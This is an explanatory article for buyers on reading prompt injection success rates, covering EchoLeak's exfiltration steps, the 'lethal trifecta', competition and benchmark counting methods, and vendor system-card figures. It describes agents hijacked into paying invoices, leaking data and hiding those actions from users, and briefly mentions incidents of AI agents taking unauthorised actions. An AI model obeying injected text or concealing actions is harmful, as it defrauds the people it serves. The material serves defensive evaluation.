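# How Buyers Should Read Prompt Injection Success Rates When No Failure Is Acceptable

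## What is a prompt injection success rate?

Prompt injection is an attack on software built around a language model, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT, Claude and Microsoft Copilot. The attacker writes text meant to make the model follow instructions that the attacker has no right to give. A prompt injection success rate, also called an attack success rate, is the share of these attacks that work in a test of the software. Vendors publish these rates as evidence of security, and buyers use them to decide how much email, money or customer data to let an AI access.

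The rates matter most for agents, which are AI models that use tools such as email, a browser or a payment system to carry out tasks. A successful injection makes a plain chatbot give a bad answer, but it can make an agent forward a file or pay a false invoice using the permissions of the employee the agent works for.

An attacker often needs no access to the agent, because they can hide an instruction in content that the agent reads during its work. This is called indirect prompt injection. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (David C, 2025), written for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of a recruiter who uses a model to score CVs. One candidate hides a sentence in a CV telling the model to approve it, and the model does. *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* (2025), from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation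 (CAISI), calls it hijacking when such an instruction leads an agent to take harmful actions.

### Why a model takes data for instructions

Older software can keep commands and data apart. When a web shop looks up a customer's name, a well-built program passes the name to the database as data, and the database never runs it as a command, whatever the customer typed.

A language model has no built-in boundary between instructions and data. It receives the developer's instructions, the user's request and the email that the agent has just opened as one sequence of tokens, or word fragments, and predicts the next token from everything so far. Developers can train a model to give less weight to commands inside documents, and they can label those documents as data. Both measures make a hijacking less likely. But as David C points out, they add a distinction that the underlying technology lacks,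 and he thinks it quite possible that nobody will ever eliminate the vulnerability completely.

Language models receive instructions and data through the same channel, a weakness the telephone network once shared. *LLMs’ Data-Control Path Insecurity* (2024) recalls that phones used to send control signals down the same line as the caller's voice, so a person could control the switch by whistling. In the 1980s, a new standard, Signaling System 7, moved the control signals to a separate channel, and whistling stopped working.

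### EchoLeak, step by step

In January 2025 researchers at the security company Aim Security found a way to make Microsoft 365 Copilot, the assistant built into Outlook, Word and Teams, leak a company's data to an outsider. They named it EchoLeak, and the public catalogue of software flaws lists it as CVE-2025-32711. Reddy and Gujral (2025), in *EchoLeak*, reconstruct the order of events:

1. An outsider sends an employee an email. It carries no malware and reads like ordinary business mail, but some of its sentences are meant for Copilot.
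2. Later the employee asks Copilot something about work. Copilot searches the employee's mail and files for relevant material and picks up the outsider's email along with the rest.
3. The model handles all of this as one text and follows the outsider's sentences. It takes sensitive details from the material in front of it and writes them into a web address inside its answer.
4. The program that displays the answer treats the address as the location of a picture and tries to load it. That request carries the details to the outsider's server.
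5. The employee sees, at most, what looks like a broken image.

The press called this a "zero-click" attack because the employee never opens the email or follows a link, though the employee does have to use Copilot for normal work. Microsoft had safeguards at several points along the path, including a filter for injected instructions, but the researchers got past each of them.

Aim Labs, which discovered the flaw, reports in *EchoLeak* that anything in the model's working context was at risk, including chat history and retrieved files, and that Copilot's default settings probably exposed most organisations that used it. Aim sells protection against this kind of attack, so it has an interest in raising alarm, but Microsoft also treated the flaw as serious. Microsoft gave it a severity score of 9.3 out of 10, according to *CVE-2025-32711* (2025), the record published by INCIBE, the Spanish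 cybersecurity institute. The US vulnerability database gave it 7.5, according to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026). These scores grade how easily an attacker can reach a flaw and how much damage it could do. They don't estimate how often an attempt works, so they are not success rates.

Aim's co-founder said its team spent about three months reverse-engineering Copilot (Goldman, 2025, *New Microsoft Copilot flaw signals broader risk of AI agents being hacked*). Microsoft then took about five months to fix the problem, and its first attempt, in April, was incomplete. Microsoft said no customer had been attacked.

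The security foundation OWASP put prompt injection first in its August 2026 list of risks to language-model applications, for the third year running. *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* (Coker, 2026) reports that prompt injection would not have made the top ten on recorded incidents alone. OWASP attributes this to security teams working hard to stop these attacks, so that few clean cases reach a public database. Victims may also not notice the attacks. Buyers therefore have little history to show them how likely an attack is to work, which is a large part of why test results carry so much weight.

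### When a hijacking becomes a loss

EchoLeak worked only because Copilot could read the employee's private files, took in an email from a stranger, and could trigger a request to an outside server through its answers. In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, Simon Willison (2025), the programmer who coined the term "prompt injection", named this combination of access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to send data out. He argues that an agent with all three lets an attacker steal data, and that the dependable defence is to remove one of them.

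Aim Labs notes that Microsoft let organisations set Copilot to ignore email from outside, which removes the untrusted content but also some of the usefulness. OpenAI's Lockdown Mode for ChatGPT, which Willison's *30 posts tagged “lethal-trifecta”* covers in an entry from June 2026, instead limits the outgoing requests that could carry data to an attacker. It does not stop injections from reaching the model, and an injected instruction can still distort an answer. Two buyers can therefore run the same model, with the same reported success rate, and face very different losses depending on which restrictions they use.

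The trifecta is a rule about data theft, so a buyer who fears fraudulent payments needs a broader rule. An agent that reads invoices from strangers and can pay them is dangerous even with no private data and no other channel to the outside. The newsletter edition of Willison's *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (2025) quotes Google's security researchers, who list "rogue actions" as a danger separate from the disclosure of sensitive data. David C's test covers both dangers by assuming that the attacker has direct access to every tool the agent can use and asking what the worst outcome would be.

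### Counting the successes

Testers report a rate because a language model's output varies from run to run, and the same hidden text can fail on one try and succeed on the next. By contrast, an ordinary software exploit tends to work every time until somebody fixes the flaw.

Testers divide the test into scenarios, each of which combines a user's task, a place where the attacker can put text, and an attacker's goal. An attempt is one try at one scenario. The attempt budget, *k*, is how many tries the attacker gets before the scenario counts as resisted. Suppose a tester runs an office agent through ten scenarios with five attempts at each. The results below are invented.

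| Scenario: user's task / attacker's goal | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Outcome within 5 tries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summarise inbox / forward a contract | – | – | – | – | – | resisted |
| Pay invoices / change a bank account number | – | – | hit | – | – | failed |
| Score CVs / approve one candidate | hit | – | – | hit | – | failed |
| Book travel / send out passport details | – | – | – | – | – | resisted |
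| Fix a software bug / copy a password | – | – | – | – | – | resisted |
| Answer a complaint / issue a refund | – | – | – | – | hit | failed |
| Compare prices / order from a fake shop | – | – | – | – | – | resisted |
| Update calendar / invite a stranger | – | hit | – | – | – | failed |
| Search shared files / send the largest ones out | – | – | – | – | – | resisted |
| Tidy a database / delete customer records | – | – | – | – | – | resisted |

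The attacker succeeded in 5 of 50 attempts, a success rate of 10% per attempt. Those successes occurred in four of the ten scenarios, so the success rate per scenario is 40% with five attempts at each (*k* = 5). The rate per scenario would have been 10% after one attempt at each, 20% after two, and 30% after three. All of these figures are correct, and a vendor could report any of them as the "attack success rate".

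In real results, the rates can be much further apart. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, ran a public competition in which 464 people attacked 13 models. Against Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, they succeeded in 0.5% of roughly 12,000 attempts but broke 13 of the 37 scored scenarios (35%) at least once. Against Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, they succeeded in 8.5% of attempts and broke all 37. The attempts against Claude come to more than 300 per scenario, far more than most published tests allow. Unlike a real attacker, the contestants could also see the agent's conversation and knew exactly which action to aim for.

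An "attempt" in that competition was a new piece of text, written by a person who could learn from earlier failures. CAISI instead counted each run of the same attack as an attempt. For each of five malicious tasks, its staff ran the same attack 25 times against an agent built on a 2024 version of Claude. The average success rate rose from 57% on a single attempt to 80% over 25 attempts. Revising an attack also raises success rates, separately from the effect of repeating it.

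If each attempt at a scenario succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in *k* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from jailbreaking, where users try to get a model to break its own rules. A 1% chance per try becomes 98% over 392 tries. The formula holds only for one scenario at a time. With CAISI's average of 57%, the formula gives an almost 100% chance of success within 25 tries, but the measured figure was 80%. Attacks succeeded often on some tasks and rarely on others, which the average hides. A buyer therefore cannot calculate the rate per scenario from a published rate per attempt, so the vendor has to report both.

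The success rate also depends on what counts as a success. In most of the competition's scenarios, an attack counted only if the agent carried out the harmful action and gave the user no sign of it. Gemini 2.5 Pro carried out the action in about 16% of attempts, nearly twice its official rate. Concealment matters a good deal to a buyer who relies on staff to catch mistakes, but much less if the action takes effect immediately, as with an instant payment.

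A success rate also doesn't measure how harmful each failure is. In the invented table, a stranger's calendar invitation and a changed bank account number each count as one failed scenario. CAISI's five tasks ranged from sending a harmless email to stealing files and demanding a ransom, and its staff recommend reading the result for each task as well as the average.

### Relative and absolute claims

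Vendors often describe progress in relative terms, saying that a product is more robust than another product or its own predecessor without stating the risk that remains. A success rate described as "a fifth of the old rate" could have fallen from 50% to 10% or from 5% to 1%. An absolute claim, such as "1% of scenarios fail within 15 tries", includes the unit, the number of attempts allowed and the remaining risk. A buyer can then ask which scenarios make up the 1%.

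The size of the gap between two models depends on the unit counted. In the competition, Gemini 2.5 Pro did 17 times worse than Claude Opus 4.5 when counted by attempts, but less than three times worse when counted by scenarios. Chouldechova and colleagues liken careless use of such ratios to a medical trial that compares two-year survival under a new drug with three-year survival under the old one. Even an accurate and impressive relative claim can be irrelevant to a buyer who cannot accept any failure. When Anthropic reported that an automatic check in its coding agent would have blocked 89% of planted dangerous commands, against 13.6% for human reviewers, Willison accepted that the check was the better choice but pointed out that it would have missed the other 11%.

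Which kind of claim is useful depends on the reader. The vendor sells the agent and usually chooses the scenarios and the attempt budget. The buyer is the organisation that picks a product and decides which tools and data to connect to it. A fair relative claim may be enough for a buyer choosing between two products. The risk owner is the person in the buying organisation who answers for the loss if an attacker hijacks the agent, perhaps the finance director for a payment or the head of data protection for a customer database. The risk owner needs the absolute figure, because losses come from the risk that remains. David C tells risk owners that prompt injection will remain a residual risk that no product removes, and that a language model may be the wrong tool if a system's security cannot tolerate that risk.

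## What can "no failure is acceptable" mean?

Imagine a finance director who wants an agent to read suppliers' invoices and pay them, and who tells the vendor that no failure is acceptable. She could mean any of these:

(a) No injection ever succeeds. The chance that an attacker's text hijacks the agent must be zero.

(b) The risk of a stated loss stays under a limit. For instance, the chance of losing more than £500,000 through the agent in a year must be below 1 in 1,000.

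(c) A stated outcome is impossible by design. For instance, no payment can go to an account outside an approved list, whatever the model does.

Any attack success rate above zero fails to meet the first demand. Under the second, the rate is one input to a longer calculation. Under the third, the rate hardly matters, because the payment system enforces the list, which the model cannot change.

### The argument for demanding zero

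People often tell Simon Willison that a defence which works 99% of the time is worthwhile, because no security fix is perfect. Willison (2025) disagrees, and his example is SQL injection, in which an attacker types a database command into something like a web form and the database runs it. His argument has four steps:

1. Some fixes are complete. Parameterised queries, which keep a customer's text separate from the database command, stop SQL injection every time.
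2. Mistakes in applying such a fix are repairable. If a developer forgets one query and somebody reports it, correcting that query restores full protection.
3. A fix that stopped only 99% of SQL injections would have left everything people do online with a database unsafe.
4. It is therefore reasonable to want a fix for prompt injection that also works every time when applied correctly.

The third step needs a defence, since a lock that keeps out 99% of burglars is a good one. Willison gives one in RedMonk's *Simon Willison on Industry’s Tardy Response to the AI Prompt Injection Vulnerability*, an interview from late 2023. Attackers keep trying until they find the 1% that works. They may then sell it or post it online, and thousands of people can use it at once. The 99% covers only the attacks in a test, and a real attacker can use others.

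This assumes that failed attempts do the attacker little harm. David C points out that attackers will probably have to refine an attack, and that a company may catch them doing so if it logs failed tool calls. If each try has a 1% chance of success and the company blocks the attacker after ten, the chance of a break-in is about 10%. With hundreds of tries, it approaches certainty. So a 99% defence is worth much more to a company that watches its logs. But monitoring doesn't help against an attacker who buys the same product, practises on it in private, and sends the victim only the finished attack.

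The first two steps hold for SQL injection, though a complete fix protects only those who apply it. David C recalls that SQL injection became known in the 1990s and that attacks peaked around 2010, when few database-backed websites had dealt with it. Better habits and safer default settings came only after a decade of breaches.

### Replies from the NCSC and OpenAI

David C's main reply is that language models have no equivalent of the parameterised query. He compares a model to a "confused deputy", a program that an outsider tricks into using its high privileges on the outsider's behalf. Engineers can repair an ordinary confused deputy, but he calls a language model "inherently confusable", so the organisation has to make attacks less likely and less damaging.

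David C and Willison agree on more than this suggests. One of the design rules David C recommends came from an online exchange between Willison and another developer, Baibhav Bista. When a model handles text from some party, its privileges should drop to that party's level. An agent reading a stranger's email could then do only what the company would let the stranger do. Both men want ordinary software to enforce the limits. They disagree about partial defences. David C thinks some are worth using, such as marking outside text as data so that the model is less likely to obey it, but he is wary of filters that block known attack phrases because attackers can reword an attack endlessly.

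In *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025), which is about the agent in its web browser, OpenAI also thinks that prompt injection, which it compares to online scams, is unlikely ever to be fully solved. OpenAI sells agents, so it benefits if customers accept some failures. The admission is still credible, because a vendor with a complete fix would have a strong reason to advertise it.

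Neither organisation's 2026 publications depart from this position. In May the NCSC co-wrote the Australian Cyber Security Centre's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026) with agencies from the United States, Canada and New Zealand. They advise organisations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks and never to give them broad access to sensitive data or critical systems. On a strict reading, that advice excludes the invoice agent. In August, after several incidents in which AI models took unauthorised actions, the NCSC issued interim advice on agents in general, pending formal guidance. *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the NCSC told organisations not to rely solely on a model's built-in safeguards, and to keep checking that an agent's autonomy is in proportion to their risk tolerance.

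In March 2026, OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) drew on the company's comparison of prompt injection with scams to recommend building systems that limit the damage even when an attack succeeds. OpenAI expects a "maximally intelligent" model to resist manipulation better than a person, but says using one won't always be feasible or affordable. Its models have become hard to hijack in some tests. GPT-5.6 Sol failed on about 0.05% of direct attacks, or one in 2,000, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026). The rate was higher when the attack arrived through tools or outside content, such as an invoice.

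No vendor, then, can sell the finance director an agent that text from strangers can never hijack. The only way to get one is to keep such text away from the agent, which would make it useless to her because it couldn't read invoices. Demanding that an agent never be hijacked is also too broad, because it would rule out an agent that attackers could only trick into adding a harmless calendar entry.

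### Staff fail too

Companies already let employees handle payments and private data, even though strangers can fool them. In 2023 UC San Diego Health, a large medical centre, sent simulated phishing emails to more than 19,500 employees over eight months, about one a month to each. Ho, Mirian and colleagues analysed the results in *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice*. In the median simulation, 10% of recipients clicked the link, and over 56% of employees clicked at least once during the study.

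The two figures differ for the same reason that an agent's success rate per attempt differs from its rate per scenario. Eight independent 10% chances give a 57% chance of at least one click, close to what Ho and colleagues measured. The match is partly luck, since some emails were far more tempting than others. But they also found that avoiding one email did little to predict whether an employee would avoid the next, so the hospital couldn't have solved the problem by finding a few careless employees.

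The result also depended heavily on the email's content. UC San Diego's *Cybersecurity Training Programs Don’t Prevent Employees from Falling for Phishing Scams* reports that 1.82% of recipients clicked a link to update their Outlook password, while 30.8% clicked one about a change to the vacation policy. Training shown right after a click cut later failures by only 2%.

These figures show that companies don't hold their staff to a standard of zero failures, so a finance director who holds only the agent to that standard needs a reason. They don't show whether people or agents are safer, because an employee who clicks may still refuse to type in a password, whereas the agent tests described earlier usually count a completed harmful action.

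The Decoder's *OpenAI admits prompt injection may never be fully solved* objects that OpenAI's comparison of prompt injection to scams shifts responsibility onto users, since companies can train people to spot scams but only the vendor can fix an agent. The hospital's results weaken the point about training, but the point about responsibility is stronger because the buyer bears the loss from a model it cannot repair.

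The researchers recommended spending on technical measures instead, including password managers that work only on the correct website. These withhold the password from a fake site even when it fools the employee. This applies the third kind of demand, that the design make an outcome impossible, to attacks on people.

### How an agent differs from a clerk

Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Publishes Guidance on Securing Agentic AI Use* reports the agency's warning that problems are harder to spot when an agent acts faster than people can review. A clerk who has paid one suspicious invoice may mention it to a colleague before paying the next, whereas an agent could pay the whole batch before anyone reviews the first. An agent also handles more invoices than any clerk, which gives an attacker more chances.

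Agents often have more authority as well. The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners describe an imaginary procurement agent with broad access to a company's financial systems, email and contracts. Few junior clerks have that much access. In the example, an attacker takes over a minor tool connected to the agent, then uses the agent's permissions to alter contracts and approve payments. These actions appear in the logs as the trusted agent's, which delays discovery. OpenAI notes that companies cap the refunds customer service staff can give because they expect some customers to mislead staff. The buyer can set the same caps for an agent, so authority is the easiest of these differences to remove.

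The last difference is that agents are copies. The vacation email fooled 30.8% of the hospital staff who received it, and not the rest, because people differ. Two companies that use the same agent run the same model, so an attack that works at one has a good chance of working at the other. Insurers call this accumulation, meaning many losses at once from one shared cause. The copies won't all fail together, since a model's output varies from run to run and customers grant different permissions. Copying also helps the defence, because a company can update every copy of a model in a way that no employer can update its staff. When OpenAI's automated testing found a new class of attacks on Atlas, the company retrained the model and sent the new version to every user.

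These differences are good reasons to restrict an agent more tightly than a clerk, but they don't make zero injections any more achievable.

### Setting a limit on losses

Under the second reading, a company accepts some risk from an agent, as it already does from fire, fraud and staff error. The risk owner sets the highest acceptable probability of losing a given amount in a given period, and "no failure" means that the risk stays within that limit. This lets the finance director compare the agent with the clerks who do the job now. But she needs to estimate how often attackers will try, how often they will succeed and what each success will cost. These estimates would normally come from past incidents, but few are on record.

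In late 2023, about fourteen months after he named prompt injection, Willison told RedMonk that he didn't know of anyone who had lost money to it, though he thought someone inevitably would. OWASP's count of incidents was still low in August 2026. OpenAI reports that most of the attacks it knows of against ChatGPT fail because the model refuses to comply.

That record is evidence of a lower risk. If hijacking an agent were an easy way to steal money, nearly three more years of growing use should have produced a long list of thefts. Because the list is short, a buyer of an ordinary office assistant with few permissions should lower their estimate of the risk.

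The record may still understate the danger. OWASP's explanation, that defenders stop many attacks before they become public cases, is plausible but hard to check. Some victims won't know they were attacked, because the agent's logs look normal. Others may record only the resulting harm. Coker describes prompt injection as a route to other harms, such as the disclosure of sensitive information, which OWASP lists separately. A company that finds its customer data online may report a leak and never trace it to the email that caused it.

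Exposure matters more for the invoice agent. If organisations follow official advice and keep agents to low-risk tasks, attackers have little to steal, and the lack of large thefts is weak evidence that an agent that can pay strangers is safe. SQL injection attacks peaked a decade or more after the flaw became known, so a quiet start doesn't mean attacks will stay rare. The record can't show that one company's payment agent has less than a 1 in 1,000 chance of a £500,000 loss this year.

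### Making one outcome impossible

The third reading avoids most of this estimation because it doesn't depend on how the model behaves. OWASP recommends that designers assume attackers will eventually get past the model, and that they limit what it can do and where its output can go.

Willison's example supports this reading better than the first. An attacker can still type a command into a parameterised query, but the database won't run it. That is enough to defeat a SQL injection attack, whereas an attacker can hijack a language model completely and still fail to get paid because the payment system rejects the account.

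The buyer has to state the outcome precisely. An approved list stops payments to unknown accounts, but it doesn't stop the agent from paying a real supplier twice, or paying a fraudster a clerk added to the list by mistake. If a refund agent can give at most £50 per customer and £1,000 per day, it can't lose more than £1,000 in a day through refunds. Smaller losses are still possible and need a limit of the second kind, so most buyers will need both kinds.

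Buyers should treat human approval of each payment as a way to lower the probability of a loss, not eliminate it. OpenAI's agents ask for confirmation before some purchases and emails, and the company tells users to check these requests carefully. But an employee who clicks a fake notice about vacation days may also approve a convincing fake invoice.

The software that enforces a restriction can also contain mistakes. TechRadar's *AI security controls are only as strong as the wider application environment* reports that in November 2026 researchers got around Lockdown Mode, the ChatGPT setting that limits outgoing requests, and reached a user's entire chat history. This fits Willison's second step because OpenAI could and did fix the mistake, but until then users had less protection than they thought. "Impossible by design" therefore means impossible if the restriction works as intended.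 A buyer's engineers can at least inspect and test a payment list much more easily than a model's judgement. The NCSC sets a similar minimum and, according to the technology news site DIGIT, considers an agent unready if the organisation cannot understand, monitor or contain what it does.

### When demanding zero is a bias

Psychologists call the tendency to overpay for removing the last of a risk, when the same money would prevent more harm elsewhere, zero-risk bias. Suppose a company faces a 1% chance each year that its agent pays a false invoice for £100,000, and a 20% chance that its staff do. For the same price, it can eliminate the agent risk or halve the staff risk. Eliminating the agent risk saves £1,000 a year on average, while halving the staff risk saves £10,000. A manager who chooses to eliminate the agent risk because it falls to zero is showing the bias. So is a manager who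 rejects the agent over its 1% risk and gives its invoices back to staff who are more likely to pay a false one.

That calculation assumes that the remaining chance of failure stays fixed, but attackers look for whatever weakness a defence has missed. If 100 tricks work on an agent and a vendor blocks 98 of them, blocking the 99th may achieve little, because attackers will use the one that is left. Blocking that one too could end the attacks, so it can make sense to pay more for the final step if it brings the success rate to zero. A vendor can't promise zero for the model, but a buyer can often get it cheaply for a single action, such as adding a new payee, by never giving the agent the power to do it. Attackers may then go back to emailing the clerks, in which case the company's total risk of fraud will fall by less than the agent's.

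Averages are also a poor guide to losses that an organisation can't survive or undo. A 1 in 1,000 chance each year of losing £10 million costs £10,000 a year on average, which sounds affordable, but the loss would close many companies. A hospital can't recall patient records once they are public. In such cases a risk owner can reasonably insist that the agent be unable to cause the loss, even if that makes the agent less useful. This becomes a bias if she applies the same standard to minor errors such as misdirected calendar invitations, or if she spends her budget pushing a vendor's attack success rate from 0.05% towards zero while the agent can still pay anyone.

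## What do vendors' published success rates measure?

Vendors publish most of their prompt injection figures in system cards, the safety documents they release with new models. One card can contain very different rates for the same model. In Anthropic's card for Claude Fable 5.1 (September 2026), attackers succeed in 0.07% of attempts against an agent that operates a computer through its screen, while an unusually strong automated attacker succeeds in 56.87% of attempts against a coding agent. Both tests allowed 200 attempts per scenario, and Anthropic switched off its special defences against injection in both.

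The tester, who may be the vendor, makes many choices before producing a rate. They decide whether to count attempts or scenarios, how many attempts to allow, and which surface to attack (the agent's working environment, such as coding or web browsing). They can test the model alone or with the vendor's safeguards (the filters, monitors and permission checks around it). They can replay old attacks or let an attacker adapt, and they define what counts as a successful attack.

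### One model, several rates

Gray Swan, a company that tests AI models by attacking them, has produced at least three rates for Claude Opus 4.5. All three give the chance that a single attempt succeeds:

- 0.5% in the public competition described earlier, where the attempts include every failed idea the contestants had.
- 2.5% when Dziemian and colleagues replayed 2,679 attacks from that competition, each of which had already beaten at least one model.
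- 4.7% on an earlier benchmark of "very strong" attacks, according to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*. With ten attempts the rate rose to 33.6%, and with 100 to 63%.

The model is the same in all three cases, but the attacks get stronger. A rate per attempt therefore depends on both the model and the attacks used, and a vendor can lower it by adding weak attacks to the set.

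### How the competition counted successes

Anthropic and OpenAI both now report results on a benchmark developed from the competition, which lasted three weeks and offered $40,000 in prizes. In 18 scenarios the agent used tools such as email or a shop's order system, in 15 it wrote code, and in eight it operated a computer by reading screenshots and moving the mouse. Gray Swan excluded four of these 41 scenarios, from an opening round, from the results.

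Each scenario started partway through a conversation and let the attacker insert text in one place. The harmful action was always close to the agent's real task. In one scenario, a user asked for urgent emails, and the attacker had to make the agent mark a message about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of the summary. This attack could make the user miss a costly deadline without stealing any data.

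Contestants could try an attack, read the agent's response, and decide whether to submit the attack for judging. They made 271,588 attempts and submitted 67,634, of which 8,648 succeeded. Dziemian and colleagues divide the successes by all attempts, which gives a success rate of 3.2% across all models. Dividing by submissions instead would give 12.8%.

A program checked whether the agent had taken the harmful action. In most scenarios, the attack counted as a success only if a language model also judged that the agent's reply hid the action from the user. This second check lowered some models' rates more than others'. About half of Gemini 2.5 Pro's harmful actions were hidden well enough to count, but only 24% of Claude Opus 4.5's were. Claude must therefore have taken the harmful action in roughly 2% of attempts, four times its official rate. A buyer whose agent makes instant payments should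 use the 2% figure.

Some vendors filter their models' inputs by default, and Gray Swan asked them to switch those filters off. The results therefore measure the models, and the products that customers buy may do better.

Dziemian and colleagues call their rates an upper bound because contestants knew more about the agent than a real attacker would. The bound applies only to attacks that use a single planted text. Contestants couldn't plant a second text in response to what the agent did, but a patient attacker could.

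The vendors had some influence over the competition. Anthropic proposed it and made suggestions about its design, Meta helped develop the scenarios, and AI companies and Britain's AI Security Institute sponsored it. Their staff are also among the co-authors. But the attackers were members of the public competing for money, and the interface hid the models' names from them, so it would have been hard for a vendor to skew the result towards its own model.

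### From competition to benchmark

Gray Swan tests models released after its competitions by replaying attacks from those competitions. The benchmark is therefore a static test, meaning it uses a fixed set of attacks written beforehand. The version in the Fable 5.1 card has 1,804 attacks in 37 scenarios, from competitions in the first half of 2026.

Gray Swan removed duplicates and chose attacks that transfer well, or work on several models. Dziemian and colleagues had found that some attacks transfer much better than others. The 44 attacks in their set that had worked on Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded 44% to 81% of the time on the other models, depending on the model. Attacks that had worked on Alibaba's much weaker Qwen3 VL succeeded 0% of the time on Claude. One family of nearly identical attacks worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models.

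Choosing attacks that transfer between models makes the benchmark harder than a random sample of the competition's attacks would be. It also leaves out attacks that work on only one model, which a criminal targeting one product would try to write.

According to Anthropic, models that took part in a competition do worse on the benchmark because contestants tailored many of the attacks to them. Anthropic therefore reports only models that did not take part. This makes the comparison fairer, but every model in it faces attacks written for other models. Gray Swan also gives the vendors it works with the attacks on their own models, to help them make the models more robust. A model trained on those attacks may do better on similar ones without being equally resistant to new ones.

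### What the 1.0% for Fable 5.1 means

On this benchmark, attackers had a 0.1% chance of beating Fable 5.1 in one attempt (*k* = 1), 0.7% in ten and 1.0% in 15. To get the last figure, Gray Swan estimates the chance that at least one of 15 attempts succeeds in each scenario, then averages those chances across scenarios. The 1.0% is therefore not the share of scenarios that failed, since one scenario out of 37 would be 2.7%.

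An average of 1.0% could mean that every scenario carries a 1% risk, or that one scenario carries a 37% risk and the other 36 carry none. The real pattern lies between these extremes, because Anthropic reports successes on two surfaces. At *k* = 15, the rate was 4.1% for computer use, 0.3% for coding and 0.0% for tool use.

The most relevant figure for the finance director's invoice agent depends on how the agent pays. If it sends payments through a software tool, the tool-use result is the closest match. If it logs in to the bank's website and clicks through the pages, the 4.1% is closer. The overall 1.0% doesn't describe the agent in either case.

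The score also depends on very few successes. Anthropic's figures add up to five in 7,124 runs, with about four runs per attack. Two or three more successes, which could easily happen by chance, would have raised the rate by about half.

Anthropic reports a 9.2% attack success rate for 15 attempts against the strongest rival model, Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash, and rates between 24% and 53% for most others. Gray Swan tested the Claude models without safeguards specific to prompt injection. Anthropic understands that Gray Swan tested rivals through their public endpoints, the connections that customers' software uses, which may or may not include extra safeguards. Any extra safeguards should have lowered the rivals' rates, so they don't explain Claude's lead, but readers can't tell from the chart how well a rival's model resists attack on its own. Gray Swan also didn't test one rival, Qwen 3.8,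 on computer use, so its average covers a different set of scenarios, which may be easier or harder than the others'.

The set of attacks also changes. Claude Opus 5 scored 2.0% at 15 attempts when it came out in July, according to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*, and 4.8% on the version of the attack set in the September card.

### When an older model answers

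Anthropic runs filters called blocking classifiers, which screen for dangerous requests about cyberattacks or biology. When one flags a request to Fable 5.1, an older model, usually Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead. Anthropic calls this a fallback, and the September card is its first to include fallbacks in the injection results.

Fallbacks made little difference on the Gray Swan benchmark. The older model answered in 23% of runs, including about half of the coding runs, and attackers succeeded about equally often against both models.

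They made a large difference in another coding test, which used Shade, Gray Swan's automated attacker. The published rate for Fable 5.1 was 9.26% of attempts, but it almost entirely measures Opus 4.8, which answered 95% of the requests that got a valid response. Fable 5.1 itself answered 369 requests, and none of those attacks succeeded.

The classifier found nothing suspicious in the 369 requests, so they may contain the weaker attacks and don't show that Fable 5.1 is immune. The 9.26% also matters, because customers who buy Fable 5.1 get the fallback with it. An attack on a coding agent may well look enough like a cyberattack to bring in the older model just when the agent is being attacked.

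Fallbacks can also make two cards hard to compare. The June 2026 card for the earlier Claude Fable 5 gave a success rate of 0.41% for adaptive coding attacks, with 200 attempts per scenario, according to the consultancy Digital Applied (2026). The September card gives 9.70% for the same model and number of attempts. In September, Opus 4.8 answered 99% of the requests sent to Fable 5. This fallback can't fully explain the increase, because the June figure for Opus 4.8 was only 2.09%. The attacks or the scenarios probably changed too.

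### Coding, computer use and browsers

Anthropic warns in the September card that static tests can give a false sense of security, and it uses Shade to get closer to an adaptive attacker, who revises the attack in response to defences or failures. Gray Swan trains Shade against earlier Claude models, on the scenarios it later uses for the test, and doesn't retrain it for the new model. Shade gets 200 attempts at each scenario. Anthropic considers this generous to the attacker, since a criminal doesn't know the target's exact set-up and risks detection with every try.

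The coding test has 40 scenarios. With Anthropic's injection safeguards off, Shade broke 31 of them at least once. Gray Swan has since trained a stronger version of Shade for longer and on more varied attacks. The new version succeeded in 56.87% of attempts and broke 38 of the 40 scenarios. Anthropic says it will use this version as its main coding test from now on. That is to its credit, because the results look much worse.

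In the computer-use test, Shade succeeded in two of 2,800 attempts. Those two successes were in different scenarios, so Anthropic can truthfully report that Shade succeeded in 0.07% of attempts or in 14% of scenarios (two of 14).

Computer use was Fable 5.1's weakest surface against Gray Swan's fixed attacks, but coding was by far its weakest against Shade. VentureBeat reports that Claude Opus 4.6, released in February, resisted all 200 attempts in a coding test, but that attacks through a graphical interface succeeded 17.8% of the time with one attempt and 78.6% with 200. A buyer can't conclude from these results that coding agents are safer than agents that use a screen, or the reverse. The result depends on the attacker, the model and, if there are fallbacks, which model answers.

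Anthropic built its own browser test, which has 110 scenarios with ten attempts at each. Professional attackers wrote the attacks against Claude Opus 4.7, and Anthropic replayed them against newer models, so the test is static. Without safeguards, 29 of the 1,100 attempts against Fable 5.1 succeeded (2.64%), across ten scenarios. Fallback models had answered in 21 of those 29 cases. Anthropic checked every success by hand and found that all were in low-severity scenarios. Published success rates rarely come with such useful information about severity.

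### What safeguards change

Anthropic published most of these results twice, with and without its prompt injection probes, which inspect what a tool returns before the model acts on it. The effect of the probes on the coding agent looks very different depending on the unit:

| Fable 5.1, coding | Attempts that succeeded | Scenarios broken (*k* = 200) |
|---|---|---|
| Older Shade, probes off | 9.26% | 31 of 40 |
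| Older Shade, probes on | 2.05% | 18 of 40 |
| Stronger Shade, probes off | 56.87% | 38 of 40 |
| Stronger Shade, probes on | 12.80% | 36 of 40 |

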